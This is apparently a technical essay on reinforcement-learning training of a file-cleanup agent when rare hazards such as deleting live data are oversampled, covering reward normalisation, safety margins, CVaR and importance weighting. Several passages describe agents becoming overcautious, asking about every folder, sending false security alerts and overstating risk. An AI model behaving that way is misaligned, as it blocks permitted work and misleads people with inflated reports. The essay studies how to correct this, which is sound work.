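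But dropping the division can go badly wrong. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model learned to call tools under separate rewards for correctness and format. With standard GRPO it used the correct format 76% of the time. Without the division its accuracy was nearly the same, but it never used the correct format. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that without the division, updates scale with rewards, so large rewards can make training unstable and small ones can make it very slow. The folder example has both problems. A group with one deletion of live data has advantages of −174 and +25, while no advantage in a stale-folder group exceeds 1. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for dividing group by group, and predicts that it helps most when the tasks still producing updates differ widely.

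A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, found this more robust than dividing by each group's own. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves the proportions between tasks within a step, but not between steps. At the natural rate, most steps contain no deletion of live data. If the agent asks about half the stale folders, the standard deviation in those steps is about 0.5. One deletion among 2,048 rollouts raises it to about 4.4, so the step with the accident counts for a ninth as much as it should. In the enriched mix, with an error rate of 5%, every step has about 20 deletions and a standard deviation near 20. The penalty keeps nearly its full relative size, so batch-level division works better with enrichment than without it.

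Another solution is to normalise each kind of penalty separately. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the trainer adds the components up before normalising, each component's weight gets multiplied by that component's standard deviation and divided by that of the total. Raising one penalty therefore also changes the effective weight of the others. Their method normalises each component first and then combines the results with the chosen weights. In the folder example, suppose deletions of live data have a weight of 200 and questions a weight of 1. In live folders both components vary within a group, while in stale folders only the questions do. The pushes towards asking and deleting then balance when the probability of live data is exactly 1/200, as they should. Girgis and colleagues caution that the method doesn't always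 preserve the original trade-off exactly.

Their experiments still favour normalising the components separately. In a grid with lava and a battery to keep charged, the agent was allowed to break each rule 1% of the time. When the components were added before normalising, violations fell to almost zero and stayed there, so the agent was more cautious than its designers had asked. In a driving benchmark, normalising separately raised compliance with the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, but the score for progress along the route fell from 0.87 to 0.80. GDPO also normalises separately, and its model used the correct format 81% of the time. *SafeDojo* (2026) takes a similar approach to training robots.

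### Three views of the margin

Developers disagree about what to do when the implied cost of an accident is higher than the true one. They can keep the higher cost as a safety margin, correct it and put the intended cost in the reward, or train with an explicitly risk-averse objective.

Keeping it is easiest to justify when the trainer divides by each group's standard deviation. Only the mix of training situations can then reflect how much an accident matters, so an enrichment factor of about 200 is correct. Some safety training already relies on the mix in this way. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) trains with GRPO in groups of eight and includes harmless prompts alongside harmful ones so that the model doesn't end up refusing everything.

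When rewards keep their size, the argument for leaving the mix uncorrected depends on uncertainty, because the penalty of 200 and the natural rate of live folders are both guesses. If 200 is right, asking about a "backup_old" folder instead of deleting it loses an average of 0.6 in reward. If the true penalty is above about 500, asking is the better choice. A developer who fears having guessed too low could reasonably accept that loss, particularly if the agent sometimes overlooks evidence of danger. Leaving the mix uncorrected also means the developer doesn't have to measure the natural rate.

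However, doubt about the penalty justifies a margin of a specific size, which is rarely 250. Since the agent minimises average loss, only the mean of the possible penalties matters. A developer who thinks 200 and 1,000 are equally likely should set the penalty at 600. The agent will then ask about "backup_old", because deleting it has an expected loss of 1.2. The developer should account for the doubt in the reward, where colleagues can see the number and dispute it.

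The main advantage of correcting the mix and stating the cost is that the stated penalty reflects how bad the accident is, and stays the same when somebody later adds scenarios or changes their shares. Elkan recommends a similar approach for the classifiers in the 2001 paper, which is to train on the data as they are, estimate probabilities, and apply the costs afterwards. Rebalancing had little effect on how well those classifiers learned, though Elkan mentions a decision-tree program that often reduced its whole tree to always predicting the common class when the other classes were rare.

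The advice can't be applied unchanged to agent training. Elkan's learner has all its examples from the start, whereas an agent's developer has to generate every rollout and would get too few live folders at the natural rate. The developer therefore has to oversample live folders and then undo the effect on costs. This requires an estimate of how often live folders appear in deployment and a trainer that preserves the size of rewards, and the correction can make updates noisier.

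The risk-averse alternative suits a developer who doesn't want to maximise average reward, perhaps because no number of successful clean-ups makes up for one user's lost data. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α is 5%, deleting "backup_old" folders has a loss of 0.4/0.05, or 8, and asking has a loss of 1, so the agent asks. No outcome can count more than 1/α times its normal weight, which caps this margin at 20. Optimising CVaR is equivalent to optimising the average under the worst of a range of possible outcome frequencies, which is useful when nobody knows the real danger rate. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) oversample risky conditions but correct for it with importance weights, so that α determines how cautious the agent is and the sampling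 only speeds up learning.

The effect depends, though, on which outcomes the worst fraction is drawn from. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for language models that takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. In the folder example, each prompt involves one folder, either live or stale. An agent that always deletes "backup_old" gives the same response every time, so its worst responses to each prompt are no worse than its typical ones, and its score is the ordinary average. To make the agent cautious about hidden danger, the trainer has to take the worst fraction across folders.

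### One belief behind several decisions

A deliberate margin looks most reasonable when the agent has only one decision to make. Suppose instead that an agent has learned from the enriched mix that one "backup_old" folder in three is live, and that it uses this belief in three ways. It decides whether to ask the user, as before. It also decides whether to alert the company's security team that other clean-up jobs are putting unprotected live data at risk. An alert takes up 50 units of the team's time and prevents a loss of 250 if the data are live, so it is worthwhile when the probability that they are live is above 0.2. The agent also uses the belief to write a risk estimate in its final report.

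| Use of the belief | Worthwhile above | At the true probability, 0.002 | At the learned probability, 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| Alert the security team | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Report the risk | No threshold | One in 500 | One in three |

The unnecessary question wastes an average of 0.6 per folder, while the unnecessary alert wastes 49.5, about 80 times as much. Since 499 alerts in 500 are false, the team will probably soon stop reading them. An error in the report's estimate can do harm in either direction. A manager who reads "one in three" may halt the clean-up or pay for new backups, and cannot know that the odds are 250 times too high.

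Oversampling by a smaller margin doesn't solve the problem. Tripling the odds would make the agent ask about "backup_old" without triggering an alert. But if a folder had a real 10% chance of holding live data, the agent would believe the chance was 25%, enough for a false alarm. Practising alerts in the same mix doesn't help either, because an alert saves an average of 83 there and still looks worth its 50. The developer could raise the penalty for false alerts to compensate, but would need the enrichment factor to know how much to raise it, and would have to make a similar correction for every other decision.

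*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of damage in models that estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The study used records of 3,369 women, about a fifth of whom had a malignancy. It trained some models on the data as collected and others on data balanced to equal numbers of malignant and benign cases, an enrichment factor of about 4.2. The balanced models were no better at telling the two groups apart, and they overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5, as the theory predicts. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they caught 69 to 75% of cancers, compared with about 30% for the ordinary models, but lowering an ordinary model's threshold to 0.19 had a similar effect. For decisions that called for a threshold of 0.3 or more, using the balanced models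 was worse than treating nobody.

An enrichment factor of 4.2 is far smaller than the folder's 250. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that oversampling inflated its model's predicted risk of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease about 18-fold before recalibration.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasting when the forecaster doesn't know what users stand to gain or lose. It proves that forecasts optimised for a single scoring rule can serve some users badly. Calibrated forecasts, where events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, serve every user well in the long run. Each user can then add a margin suited to their own decision, which is impossible if the forecast already contains a hidden margin.

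It is less certain whether a language-model agent holds a single belief of this kind. The medical models output a probability, whereas an agent may learn only the habit of asking, with no effect on its alerts or reports. Uncorrected oversampling is therefore easiest to defend when the agent can only ask or delete and the trainer discards the size of the penalty. If the agent also raises alarms or states risks, the developer should correct for the oversampling and set the penalty for each error separately, using a trainer that preserves the sizes of those penalties.

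## Importance weights for an enriched mix

An agent trained on the enriched mix acts as if the penalty for losing live data were about 250 times the one its developer chose. The developer can correct this and still keep every extra live folder in training by multiplying each task's contribution to the update by the mix weight, w = p/q, which is 0.005 for a live folder and about 1.249 for a stale one.

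### Why the weighted update is right on average

Let g be the update from one task before weighting, and let E[g | s] be the average of g over the tasks in stratum s. A task from stratum s comes up in training with probability qₛ, so the average weighted update is

Σ qₛ × (pₛ/qₛ) × E[g | s]

= Σ pₛ × E[g | s]

Both sums run over all the strata. The second line is the average update the trainer would get if tasks arrived at their natural rates. The weighted update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment gradient, the direction that most improves the agent's average reward in real use. Its errors average out to zero, but any single update can still be wrong, and uneven weights can make the error larger.

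The proof assumes that every stratum that occurs in deployment also appears in the training mix, since no weight can make up for missing folders. It also assumes that the tasks within each stratum have the same distribution in training as in deployment, and that the developer knows p.

In the enriched mix, for example, one in three folders named "backup_old" holds live data. Each live folder has a weight of 0.005, and the two stale folders for every live one have a combined weight of about 2.5. Live folders therefore make up 0.2% of the total weight, which is the true probability in deployment that a folder with this name is live. The weighted average penalty for deleting such a folder is 0.4, the correct value, and the agent learns to delete it.

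The trainer should multiply the advantage by the weight. If it multiplied the rewards instead and then divided by the group's standard deviation, the weight would cancel, just as the size of the penalty does. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the weight brings the advantages for the two kinds of folder to a similar scale. In a live-folder group with one deletion in eight, the deletion's advantage goes from −174 to −0.87. In a stale-folder group with one needless question in eight, the question's advantage goes from −0.88 to −1.09.

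### Two other weights in the same trainer

Trainers of language-model agents already use importance weights for other purposes, and it is easy to confuse them with the mix weight.

| Weight | Ratio | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Mix weight | A stratum's share of deployment to its share of training | Some kinds of task appear too often in training |
| Policy ratio | An action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it | The agent has changed since it generated the rollout |
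| Replay weight | An even chance of drawing a stored experience to its actual chance | The trainer replays some stored experiences more than others |

A trainer needs the policy ratio because it often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, and the policy changes after the first. *LEEPS* (2026), which proposes a way to choose training prompts, gives the usual form. For each token, the trainer multiplies the ratio by the advantage twice, once with the ratio as it is and once with the ratio clipped to a narrow range around 1. It uses the smaller product. When that is the clipped one, the token contributes nothing to the update, which keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

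The mix weight has to stay outside this clipping. If a trainer multiplied the policy ratio by it and clipped the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, the ratio would start at 0.005 for a live folder, where deletion has a negative advantage, and at 1.249 for a stale folder, where deletion has a positive advantage. With those signs, the smaller product would be the clipped one in both cases, so the agent would learn nothing from its deletions of either kind of data.

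Replay weights come from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, who trained agents to play Atari games from a memory of past moves. Their trainer replayed a move more often if the agent had predicted its outcome badly. To correct for this, it gave move i the weight

(1/N × 1/P(i))^β

where N is the number of moves in memory and P(i) is the chance of drawing move i. With β at 1, the weights fully restore an even draw from the memory. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training. They reasoned that a small bias does little harm while the policy is still changing quickly, and matters most when training is about to settle. The agent outperformed one with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

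If the replay memory was filled from the enriched mix, drawing from it evenly does not reproduce the deployment distribution. A fifth of the folders in that memory are live, and full replay weights would restore that fifth rather than the deployment rate. So a trainer that both enriches the mix and replays old rollouts by priority needs both corrections, and multiplies the two weights.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses both replay weights and policy ratios to train language-model agents. The method, FreshPER, gradually lowers the priority of old rollouts, because a rollout that was informative a thousand updates ago may no longer be. Without that change, prioritised replay did worse than no replay on most tasks. When agents answered questions using a search engine, success peaked at 34% with unmodified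 prioritised replay, 51% without replay and 74% with FreshPER. Mix weights don't go out of date in this way, because they depend only on p and q, which don't change as the agent learns.

Ma and colleagues also tested FreshPER with and without the replay weights on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. The weights raised peak success only from 26.6% to 28.1%, but the agent trained with them was the only one still at its peak when training ended. This fits the view of Schaul and colleagues that correction matters most late in training. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one small game and a model with half a billion parameters, and the weights corrected for replay, not for an enriched mix.

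### Tuning the rate of rare events

The early method most similar to the mix weight is in a 2008 paper by Frank and colleagues. They adapted a method that used policy ratios, replacing the probabilities of actions with the probabilities of events in the environment. In their setting, a rare event such as a network failure can occur at any moment with a small known probability ε, whatever the agent does. The developer has a simulator and can change only the rate of rare events in it.

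Their algorithm estimates how well a fixed policy will do from each state. It works as follows:

1. The simulator starts with a rare-event rate, ε̂, of one half.
2. The policy picks an action, and the simulator decides at rate ε̂ whether a rare event follows.
3. The algorithm computes the weight for this one step. It is ε/ε̂ if a rare event occurred and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if not.
4. It multiplies the reward plus the discounted value of the next state by this weight, and moves its estimate for the current state towards the result.
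5. It updates a running average of how much rare events contribute to the value of the state, T, or of how much normal steps contribute, U. Both averages count events at their true frequency.
6. It sets the new rate to |T|/(|T| + |U|), kept a little away from 0 and 1, and returns to step 2.

With ε at 0.001 and ε̂ at 0.2, step 3 gives the two mix weights in the folder example. The last step chooses ε̂ by giving rare events a share of the simulation proportional to their share of the total reward or penalty. Suppose the agent deletes live folders 5% of the time and asks about stale ones 5% of the time. Live folders then account for an average penalty of 0.011 per task and stale ones for 0.050, so the rule sets the share of live folders at 18%. Once the agent deletes only 1% of live folders, the share falls to about 6%.

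Frank and colleagues first tried this on small random environments in which a rare event had a probability of 0.001 at each step. They gave an ordinary algorithm 2,300 steps for every step they gave their own, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one rare event, but it still made larger errors. Their algorithm altered only one probability in the simulator, and a competing method that could alter all of them did no better.

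In a larger test, the policy built and maintained a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. There was about a 0.9% chance each day that a link would fail and leave traffic undelivered. The algorithm raised this to 15.5%, an enrichment factor of about 20, and its estimates settled quickly. The ordinary method's estimates were far noisier but eventually reached the same value, as expected if the weights remove the bias.

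This method evaluates a policy without improving it. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also improves the policy. Its agent moves a mobile user's computing jobs between nearby servers and decides whether to pay for a backup in case a server fails. The agent learns by Q-learning, which improves the policy as it estimates the value of each action. It uses the same weights as the earlier method and nearly the same rule for the failure rate. *FIRE* proves that the agent converges to the best policy for the true failure rate, even though it trains on many more failures. In simulations, ordinary Q-learning left the system exposed to high costs when servers failed.

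### Learning the sampling distribution with the policy

Both of these methods require the developer to know in advance which events matter. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) instead has the trainer learn which simulator settings, such as wind speed or friction, produce instructive rollouts. The trainer uses a policy gradient, like the one in the folder example.

Each round of OFFER begins with one rollout, for which the simulator draws its conditions from the current sampling distribution. The trainer then computes the rollout's weight by dividing the probability of those conditions in the real environment by their probability in the simulator. The agent's action probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel. If the environment makes several random draws during a rollout, the trainer multiplies their ratios. A task with ten folders, each live with probability 0.2 in training, would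 have a weight of about 9.2 if all ten were stale and about 0.04 if one was live.

The trainer multiplies the policy gradient by this weight and updates the policy. It uses a separate step size for each parameter, because some parameters may matter only in rare events, where the penalties are much larger. It then estimates how a small change to the sampling distribution would affect the variance of the weighted gradient, and adjusts the distribution to reduce that variance. The next round starts from the new policy and the new distribution.

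The weights always match the current sampling distribution, so the gradient stays unbiased as that distribution changes. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that, under certain technical conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum for the real environment. A poor sampling distribution only slows convergence, provided it gives every possible rollout some chance of occurring.

The experiment tested OFFER on mountain car, a standard task in which a car has to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, a rare event multiplied all penalties by 1,000 and shifted the landscape to the right, so the car had to change direction at different points. The baseline was an ordinary policy gradient with the event at its natural rate. All results are averages over 48 runs.

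In one version, the agent could see whether the event had occurred and had separate parameters for the two cases. OFFER learned to sample the event about 80% of the time. The ordinary method improved on normal episodes but made almost no progress overall, because the rare event accounted for most of the average penalty. OFFER learned more slowly on normal episodes but did far better overall.

In the other version, the agent couldn't see the event and had to use one policy for both landscapes. OFFER now sampled the event about 90% of the time and again did much better. It started more slowly on normal episodes but soon caught up, because what the agent learned in rare events also helped in normal ones.

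The learned rates are plausible. If the car did equally well in both landscapes, rare events would account for about 91% of the average penalty, so Frank and colleagues' rule would also give a rate near 0.9. At that rate, the weights are about 0.011 for a rare event and 9.9 for a normal episode.

These results show that enrichment with weights beats no enrichment. Ciosek and Whiteson did not train an agent on the enriched episodes without the weights, so we can't tell from these results how much the weights contributed. The argument about ambiguous folders implies that leaving out the weights should do the most harm when the event is hidden.

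OFFER would also be hard to apply to a language model, since it needs the variance of the gradient over all parameters. *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models trained with GRPO, the size of a rollout's advantage closely tracked the size of its gradient. A trainer can therefore use the advantage to estimate which rollouts have large gradients without computing those gradients.

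### Does weighting cancel the enrichment?

Oversampling live folders doesn't change the average update if each one has a weight of 0.005. At the natural rate, a training step has 0.256 live folders on average, each with full weight. In the enriched mix, it has 51, with a combined weight of 0.256.

Saxena and Scheinker (2026) raise this objection in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*. They trained agents from a fixed log of past experience and replayed unusual moments more often. They report that training with full correction matched uniform sampling, so they dropped the weights. In one experiment, 5% of the log came from a remote part of a grid. An agent trained with uniform sampling found its way out of that area from 88% of starting points, while the best of their uncorrected schemes reached 99%. The result is consistent with a theorem in *An Equivalence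 between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) that changing the sampling has the same average effect as changing the loss function, so a weight can undo either change.

But replaying a log adds no information. Saxena and Scheinker's trainer showed the agent the same few moments again, whereas an enriched mix produces new rollouts in new folders. Suppose that in one live folder in 500, the only sign of danger is a lock file from an obscure database program. In a million tasks at the natural rate, the agent would see two such folders. In the enriched mix it would see 400, with a combined weight of 2. Their average contribution to the policy update is the same, but the agent learns from 400 different examples, and its training no longer depends on what it happened to do in two.

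In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) make a similar distinction for agents that learn many tasks at once. They argue that a trainer who samples tasks evenly and only gives the hard ones more weight still has too little data about them. Their method collects more rollouts from the hard tasks, and it improved results on the worst-performing task in simulated robot manipulation benchmarks. They did not weight the tasks back to an even share, so their results support collecting the extra data but don't test the correction.

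Mohri and colleagues tested sampling and correction together. Their trainer was more likely to select short rollouts with large advantages from each batch, and it used importance weights to keep the objective unchanged. An eight-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded standard GRPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics with 51% fewer tokens in the update stage. Some of that saving came from choosing shorter rollouts, but the rest suggests that the weights don't cancel every benefit of uneven sampling.

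Many small steps can also be safer than a few large ones. Schaul and colleagues point out that a gradient is accurate only close to the current parameters, so a large step can do damage. At the natural rate, a deletion of live data is rare and produces one large update, with an advantage of −174. In the enriched mix, about 200 small updates, each with a weighted advantage of −0.87, add up to the same total, and the trainer computes a new gradient between steps.

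### Weighting only the ambiguous folders

Part of the objection still holds. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a survey, notes that removing bias from prioritised replay slows learning from the data that the trainer chose to highlight. The same applies when an agent is learning not to delete a folder that a program is writing to. With a weight of 0.005, the average push away from deleting it is no stronger than it would be without enrichment. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, offsets this a little because it enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are always small, but this helps only with parameters that are affected by almost nothing except live folders.

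For clear hazards, this slowdown may have no benefit. Jiang and colleagues' argument implies that the best response to a recent write is the same under every mix that contains live folders. A developer could therefore leave clear hazards at a weight of 1 and apply mix weights only where the agent can't tell live folders from stale ones. None of the work discussed here tests this scheme. But if the agent can choose its action for each history separately, multiplying the weights of all tasks that share a history by the same number doesn't change which action is best, so only the ratio between live and stale folders that look alike has to be right. Saxena and Scheinker's grid is consistent with this, since the agent could see where it was and did well there without weights.

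One weakness of the scheme is that a hazard can be clear at the end of a rollout but ambiguous at the start. Suppose one live folder in ten shows a recent write, but only after the agent lists the files. If the folders that show one keep a weight of 1, the agent will learn to act, before looking, as if one folder in 49 were live, when the true rate is one in a thousand. If looking carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent will inspect every folder, although in deployment it would do better to delete without looking. Only hazards that are clear from the start can therefore safely keep a weight of 1.

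The other weakness is that the agent may not distinguish between cases. In the extreme case, an agent that has to treat every folder alike would delete them all under full mix weights, as it would at the natural rate. If clear hazards (the one in ten live folders with a recent write) keep a weight of 1, always deleting has a weighted average loss of about 4.2 and always asking about 1, so the agent asks about everything. With a weight of up to about 0.2, deleting remains the better default, and even a weight of 0.1 gives clear hazards 20 times the influence they have under the mix weight. A weight in this range seems a more sensible starting point than either extreme, though the exact limit depends on how many hazards are clear.

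A developer could also vary the weights over time, as Schaul and colleagues do. Training would begin without them, so that the agent quickly learns the clear signs, and end with full weights, so that it unlearns its excessive caution about "backup_old". The weights can correct this caution only once β passes about 0.83, because the best action for such a folder doesn't change until then. By that point the agent may have stopped deleting these folders altogether, and the weights have no effect on groups in which every rollout asks. The developer should therefore make sure that the agent still tries deletion now and then.

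SAMPLR, Jiang and colleagues' correction, avoids small weights entirely. At each decision, the trainer redraws the hidden facts from their true probabilities given everything the agent has observed, and scores the action against the redrawn facts. For a "backup_old" folder, the redrawn data would be live one time in 500, its natural rate. For a folder with a recent write, the data would always be live, so the full penalty of 200 would apply. The trainer needs a sandbox that it can reset to the moment of decision with different data in the folder. It also needs the true probability of danger for every history, which is easy to calculate for three signs and much harder for a directory full of logs.

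## The variance of importance weights, and when weights lose their effect

Mix weights make the update right on average, but if they are very uneven, a few heavily weighted tasks can determine a whole training step. The folder example avoids this problem because its largest weight is about 1.25, but other mixes don't. Even moderate weights can lose their effect if the network memorises its training tasks.

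### How much noise the weights add

Averaged over the training mix, a mix weight always equals 1. Its unevenness shows up in the second moment, which is the average of the squared weight:

E[w²] = Σ qₛ × (pₛ/qₛ)² = Σ pₛ²/qₛ

If the training mix has the same proportions as deployment, every weight is 1, so the second moment of the weights is also 1. In the folder example, the second moment is 0.001²/0.2 + 0.999²/0.8, or about 1.25, and stale folders contribute nearly all of it.

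Statisticians convert this figure into an effective sample size, the number of unweighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate. *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) gives it as N/E[w²] for N samples. A batch of 256 folders therefore has an effective size of about 205, or 80% of its actual size. A trainer can also estimate it from the weights in a single batch by dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares.

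By this measure, the enriched mix wastes a fifth of every batch. But the measure depends only on the weights and ignores the updates they multiply. Let Gₛ be the average squared length of the update from a task in stratum s. At natural rates, the stratum adds pₛGₛ to the second moment of the update. In the weighted mix it adds

qₛ × wₛ² × Gₛ = wₛ × pₛGₛ

so each stratum's term changes by a factor equal to its own weight. The term for live folders falls 200-fold, while the term for stale folders rises 1.25-fold. Weighting leaves the mean update unchanged, so a fall in the second moment is also a fall in the variance.

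To compare the totals, suppose the agent deletes 5% of live folders and needlessly asks about 5% of stale ones. The squared advantage can stand in for Gₛ, because Mohri and colleagues found that advantages closely track gradient size.

| Contribution to the second moment of the update | Natural mix | Enriched mix with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Live folders | 1.88 | 0.009 |
| Stale folders | 0.047 | 0.059 |
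| Total | 1.93 | 0.069 |

The total falls 28-fold, although the effective sample size suggests a loss. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that effective sample size predicts the variance only under certain conditions, such as a weak correlation between weights and gradients. The correlation is strong in the enriched mix because the folders with the largest gradients have the smallest weights. A low effective sample size is a good warning of extreme weights, but a developer who wants to know whether enrichment reduces noise should measure the variance of the update, the quantity that OFFER's sampler minimises.

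### Where the variance becomes severe

Large weights occur in strata that the developer has undersampled. If the developer raises hazards to a share q of training and shrinks everything else in proportion, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − q), which is 1.25 at a share of 20% and 2 at a share of 50%. Weights become much larger when the developer adds so many special scenarios that some common kind of work nearly disappears from training.

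For example, questions about files might make up 30% of deployment but only 1% of the training mix. Each of these questions then has a weight of 30. The second moment of the weights is about 9.5, so a batch of 256 tasks has an effective sample size of about 27. A batch contains 2.6 file questions on average, but about one batch in 13 contains none, so its update includes no data from 30% of real use. A batch with five gives them nearly twice the influence they should have.

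Weights grow much faster when they multiply. Suppose an agent works through 100 steps, and at each one there is a 0.001 chance that another program starts writing to the folder. The developer raises this chance to 0.2 at every step. The weight for the episode is the product of 100 one-step weights, and if the steps are independent, their second moments multiply too:

1.2475¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4,000,000,000

About 90% of such episodes pass without interruption in deployment, but only one in five billion would in training. An uninterrupted episode would have a weight of 4.4 billion, but the trainer will practically never draw one. A typical training episode contains 20 interruptions and has a weight of about 10⁻³⁸. The weights are still correct on average, but no practical number of rollouts would come near that average. Even over ten steps, the effective sample size is only 11% of the actual one.

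*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used a stroke registry to try to estimate how well a different treatment policy would have worked. It weighted each patient by the product of the policy ratios over their successive treatments. The largest weight reached 9.8 × 10¹⁴, and 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6.

The policy ratio for a language model's whole response is also a product, with one factor for every token. *VESPO* (2026) states that the variance of this ratio grows exponentially with the length of the response. Huang and colleagues saw the effects when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rollouts from a policy up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the policy moved abruptly away from the one that had produced the rollouts, and accuracy dropped sharply. A trainer that also uses mix weights multiplies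 them by the policy ratios. If the two are independent, and the effective sample size would be 50% of the batch with the policy ratios alone and 80% with the mix weights alone, it is 40% with both.

A developer can avoid multiplying weights across steps by sampling the danger once per episode. In deployment, about 9.5% of 100-step episodes contain at least one interruption. The developer can raise this share to 50% and leave the pattern of interruptions within those episodes unchanged, so most of them still contain just one. Each episode then gets a single weight, however many steps it has. The weight is 0.19 for episodes with an interruption and 1.81 for those without, and the effective sample size is 60% of the actual number of episodes. The folder example also samples the danger only once, so its weights don't depend on how many steps the agent takes.

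Another option is to weight one step at a time and use a learned estimate of future reward for everything after it, as Frank and colleagues did. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, also set a minimum sampling probability for each event, which keeps every one-step weight bounded. In a small grid world where an agent failed about four times in a thousand, their method needed 552 episodes to estimate the failure rate, compared with 19,306 for ordinary simulation. GRPO does not include such an estimate of future reward, so an agent's developer would have to train one.

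### What the remedies distort

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights. According to *PipelineRL* (2025), trainers of language models commonly cap policy ratios. Capping mix weights gives the neglected strata less influence than they have in deployment. Some trainers also discard any sample whose policy ratio is too extreme. Discarding tasks with a mix weight of 30 would remove almost a third of real use from training.

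A cap of 10 wouldn't affect the folder example, but a lower limit on the weights would be a problem. If a trainer raised every weight below 0.1 to 0.1, live folders would keep 20 times their natural odds. An inflation factor of only 2.5 is enough to make asking the better choice, so an agent that can't tell live folders from stale ones would keep asking about "backup_old".

A smoother alternative raises every weight to a power α between 0 and 1. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, prove that such weights are exactly right for a distribution between the two original ones. For mix weights, this distribution gives each stratum a share proportional to

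pₛ^α × qₛ^(1−α)

When the weights are raised to the power α = 0.5, live folders make up 1.6% of the weighted data. Their odds are still about 16 times too high, because the exponent reduces an enrichment factor of k to k^(1−α). Here k is 250, and its square root is about 16. "backup_old" would then appear to hold live data 3% of the time, so the agent would still ask.

TETPO tempers policy ratios only as far as needed to keep the effective sample size above a target, by picking the largest α that does so for each group of rollouts. With rollouts from a policy 32 updates old, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 44.4% on five sets of mathematics problems when trained with TETPO, against 42.3% with the best competing method. The folder weights need no tempering, and a similar rule would leave them unchanged under any target up to 80%.

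Here is how three remedies affect the stratum with 30% of deployment and 1% of the mix:

| Remedy | Its share of the total weight (30% is correct) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 11% |
| Cap weights at 10 | 12.5% | 43% |
| Raise weights to the power 0.5 | 6% | 79% |
| Draw half of all tasks at their natural rates | 30% | 86% |

The last remedy is a defensive mixture, the only one in the table that adds no bias. If a fraction λ of the tasks comes from the natural mix, no stratum's share can fall below λ times its deployment rate, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that this bounds the variance. Each task's weight should be calculated from its stratum's share of the combined mix, whichever part of the mix the task came from. In the example, half of the tasks come from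 the natural mix, the stratum's combined share is 15.5%, and the weight is 1.9. The drawback is that this half of the batch is no longer available for enrichment.

Self-normalised weights divide by the sum of the weights in the batch instead of the number of tasks. This prevents a batch with several heavy tasks from producing a huge update. It also introduces a bias that vanishes as batches grow but can be large in small batches. With 256 tasks, the neglected stratum gets 28% of the weight on average, close to the correct 30%. With eight tasks it gets 7%, because most batches contain none of it and the other tasks then get all the weight. A trainer that splits a batch across machines should therefore sum the weights across all of them before dividing.

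The choice of which tasks' weights to normalise together also matters. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues normalise policy ratios within each group of rollouts for the same prompt, because normalising across prompts would change how much each prompt counts. Mix weights need to be normalised across prompts instead. All eight rollouts in a group have the same mix weight, so dividing by the group's sum would cancel it and leave the agent with the uncorrected enriched mix.

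Per-decision weights help when rewards arrive during an episode. An event at step 50 can't have affected a reward at step 10, so the trainer multiplies the step-10 reward only by the weights of the first ten steps. This is unbiased, and in the 100-step example it cuts the second moment of the weight on that reward from four billion to about nine. It doesn't help with a reward at the last step, and agent tasks often give the whole reward at the end. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) therefore also computes weights over short windows of an episode and caps them. In the folder setting, a window would not correct for oversampled events outside it.

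### Clipping and adaptive optimisers

PPO's clipping can weaken the mix weight even when the weight is applied outside the clipping. An action stops contributing once the updates have pushed its policy ratio past the clipping limit, and a larger mix weight pushes the ratio there sooner without changing the limit. If the trainer makes four updates from one batch, a task with a weight of 30 may reach its limit after the first update and contribute nothing to the other three, while tasks with smaller weights contribute to all four. Its influence is then well below 30 times that of a task with a weight of 1. The developer can detect this by recording how often clipping occurs in each stratum, and can reduce it by making fewer updates per batch.

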